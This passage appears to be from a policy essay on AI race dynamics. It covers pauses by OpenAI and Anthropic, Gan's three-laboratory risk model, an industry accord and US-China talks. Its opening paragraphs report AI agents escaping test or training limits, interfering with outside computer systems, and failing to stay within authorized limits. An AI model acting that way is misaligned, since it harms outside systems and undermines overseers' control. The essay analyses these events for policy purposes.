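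OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work that summer, after AI agents escaped the limits on their tests or training and interfered with outside computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

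In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These costly decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. In Armstrong's model, two teams this close would have taken very few precautions. But the companies acted only after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. The companies also had selfish reasons to be careful, since few customers want a model that ignores its limits. Their pauses are therefore better evidence of how they respond to visible failures than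 of how they would treat a danger that had not yet appeared.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators could help each company trust that the other was being careful, but neither promise limited how fast they could develop AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

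Gan uses a model with three laboratories to show why separate promises to slow down may achieve little. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common limit on research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common limit.

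The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario, which also affects the model's estimate of how much safety research helps. The model's numbers are therefore illustrative, but they help in judging the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the accord on 29 September. It provides for safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. Gan concluded in November that it would not slow the race, although its audits could reduce the risk by improving safety.

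The talks that the United States and China agreed to in September face a further difficulty, because a pause that froze current positions would preserve the American lead, much as Churchill's proposed naval holiday would have preserved Britain's. The two sides have not even settled on a name for the talks. Washington calls them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement reported by the Express Tribune refers only to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reporting accidents and sharing safety methods should be easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of development, because neither country would have to accept second place.
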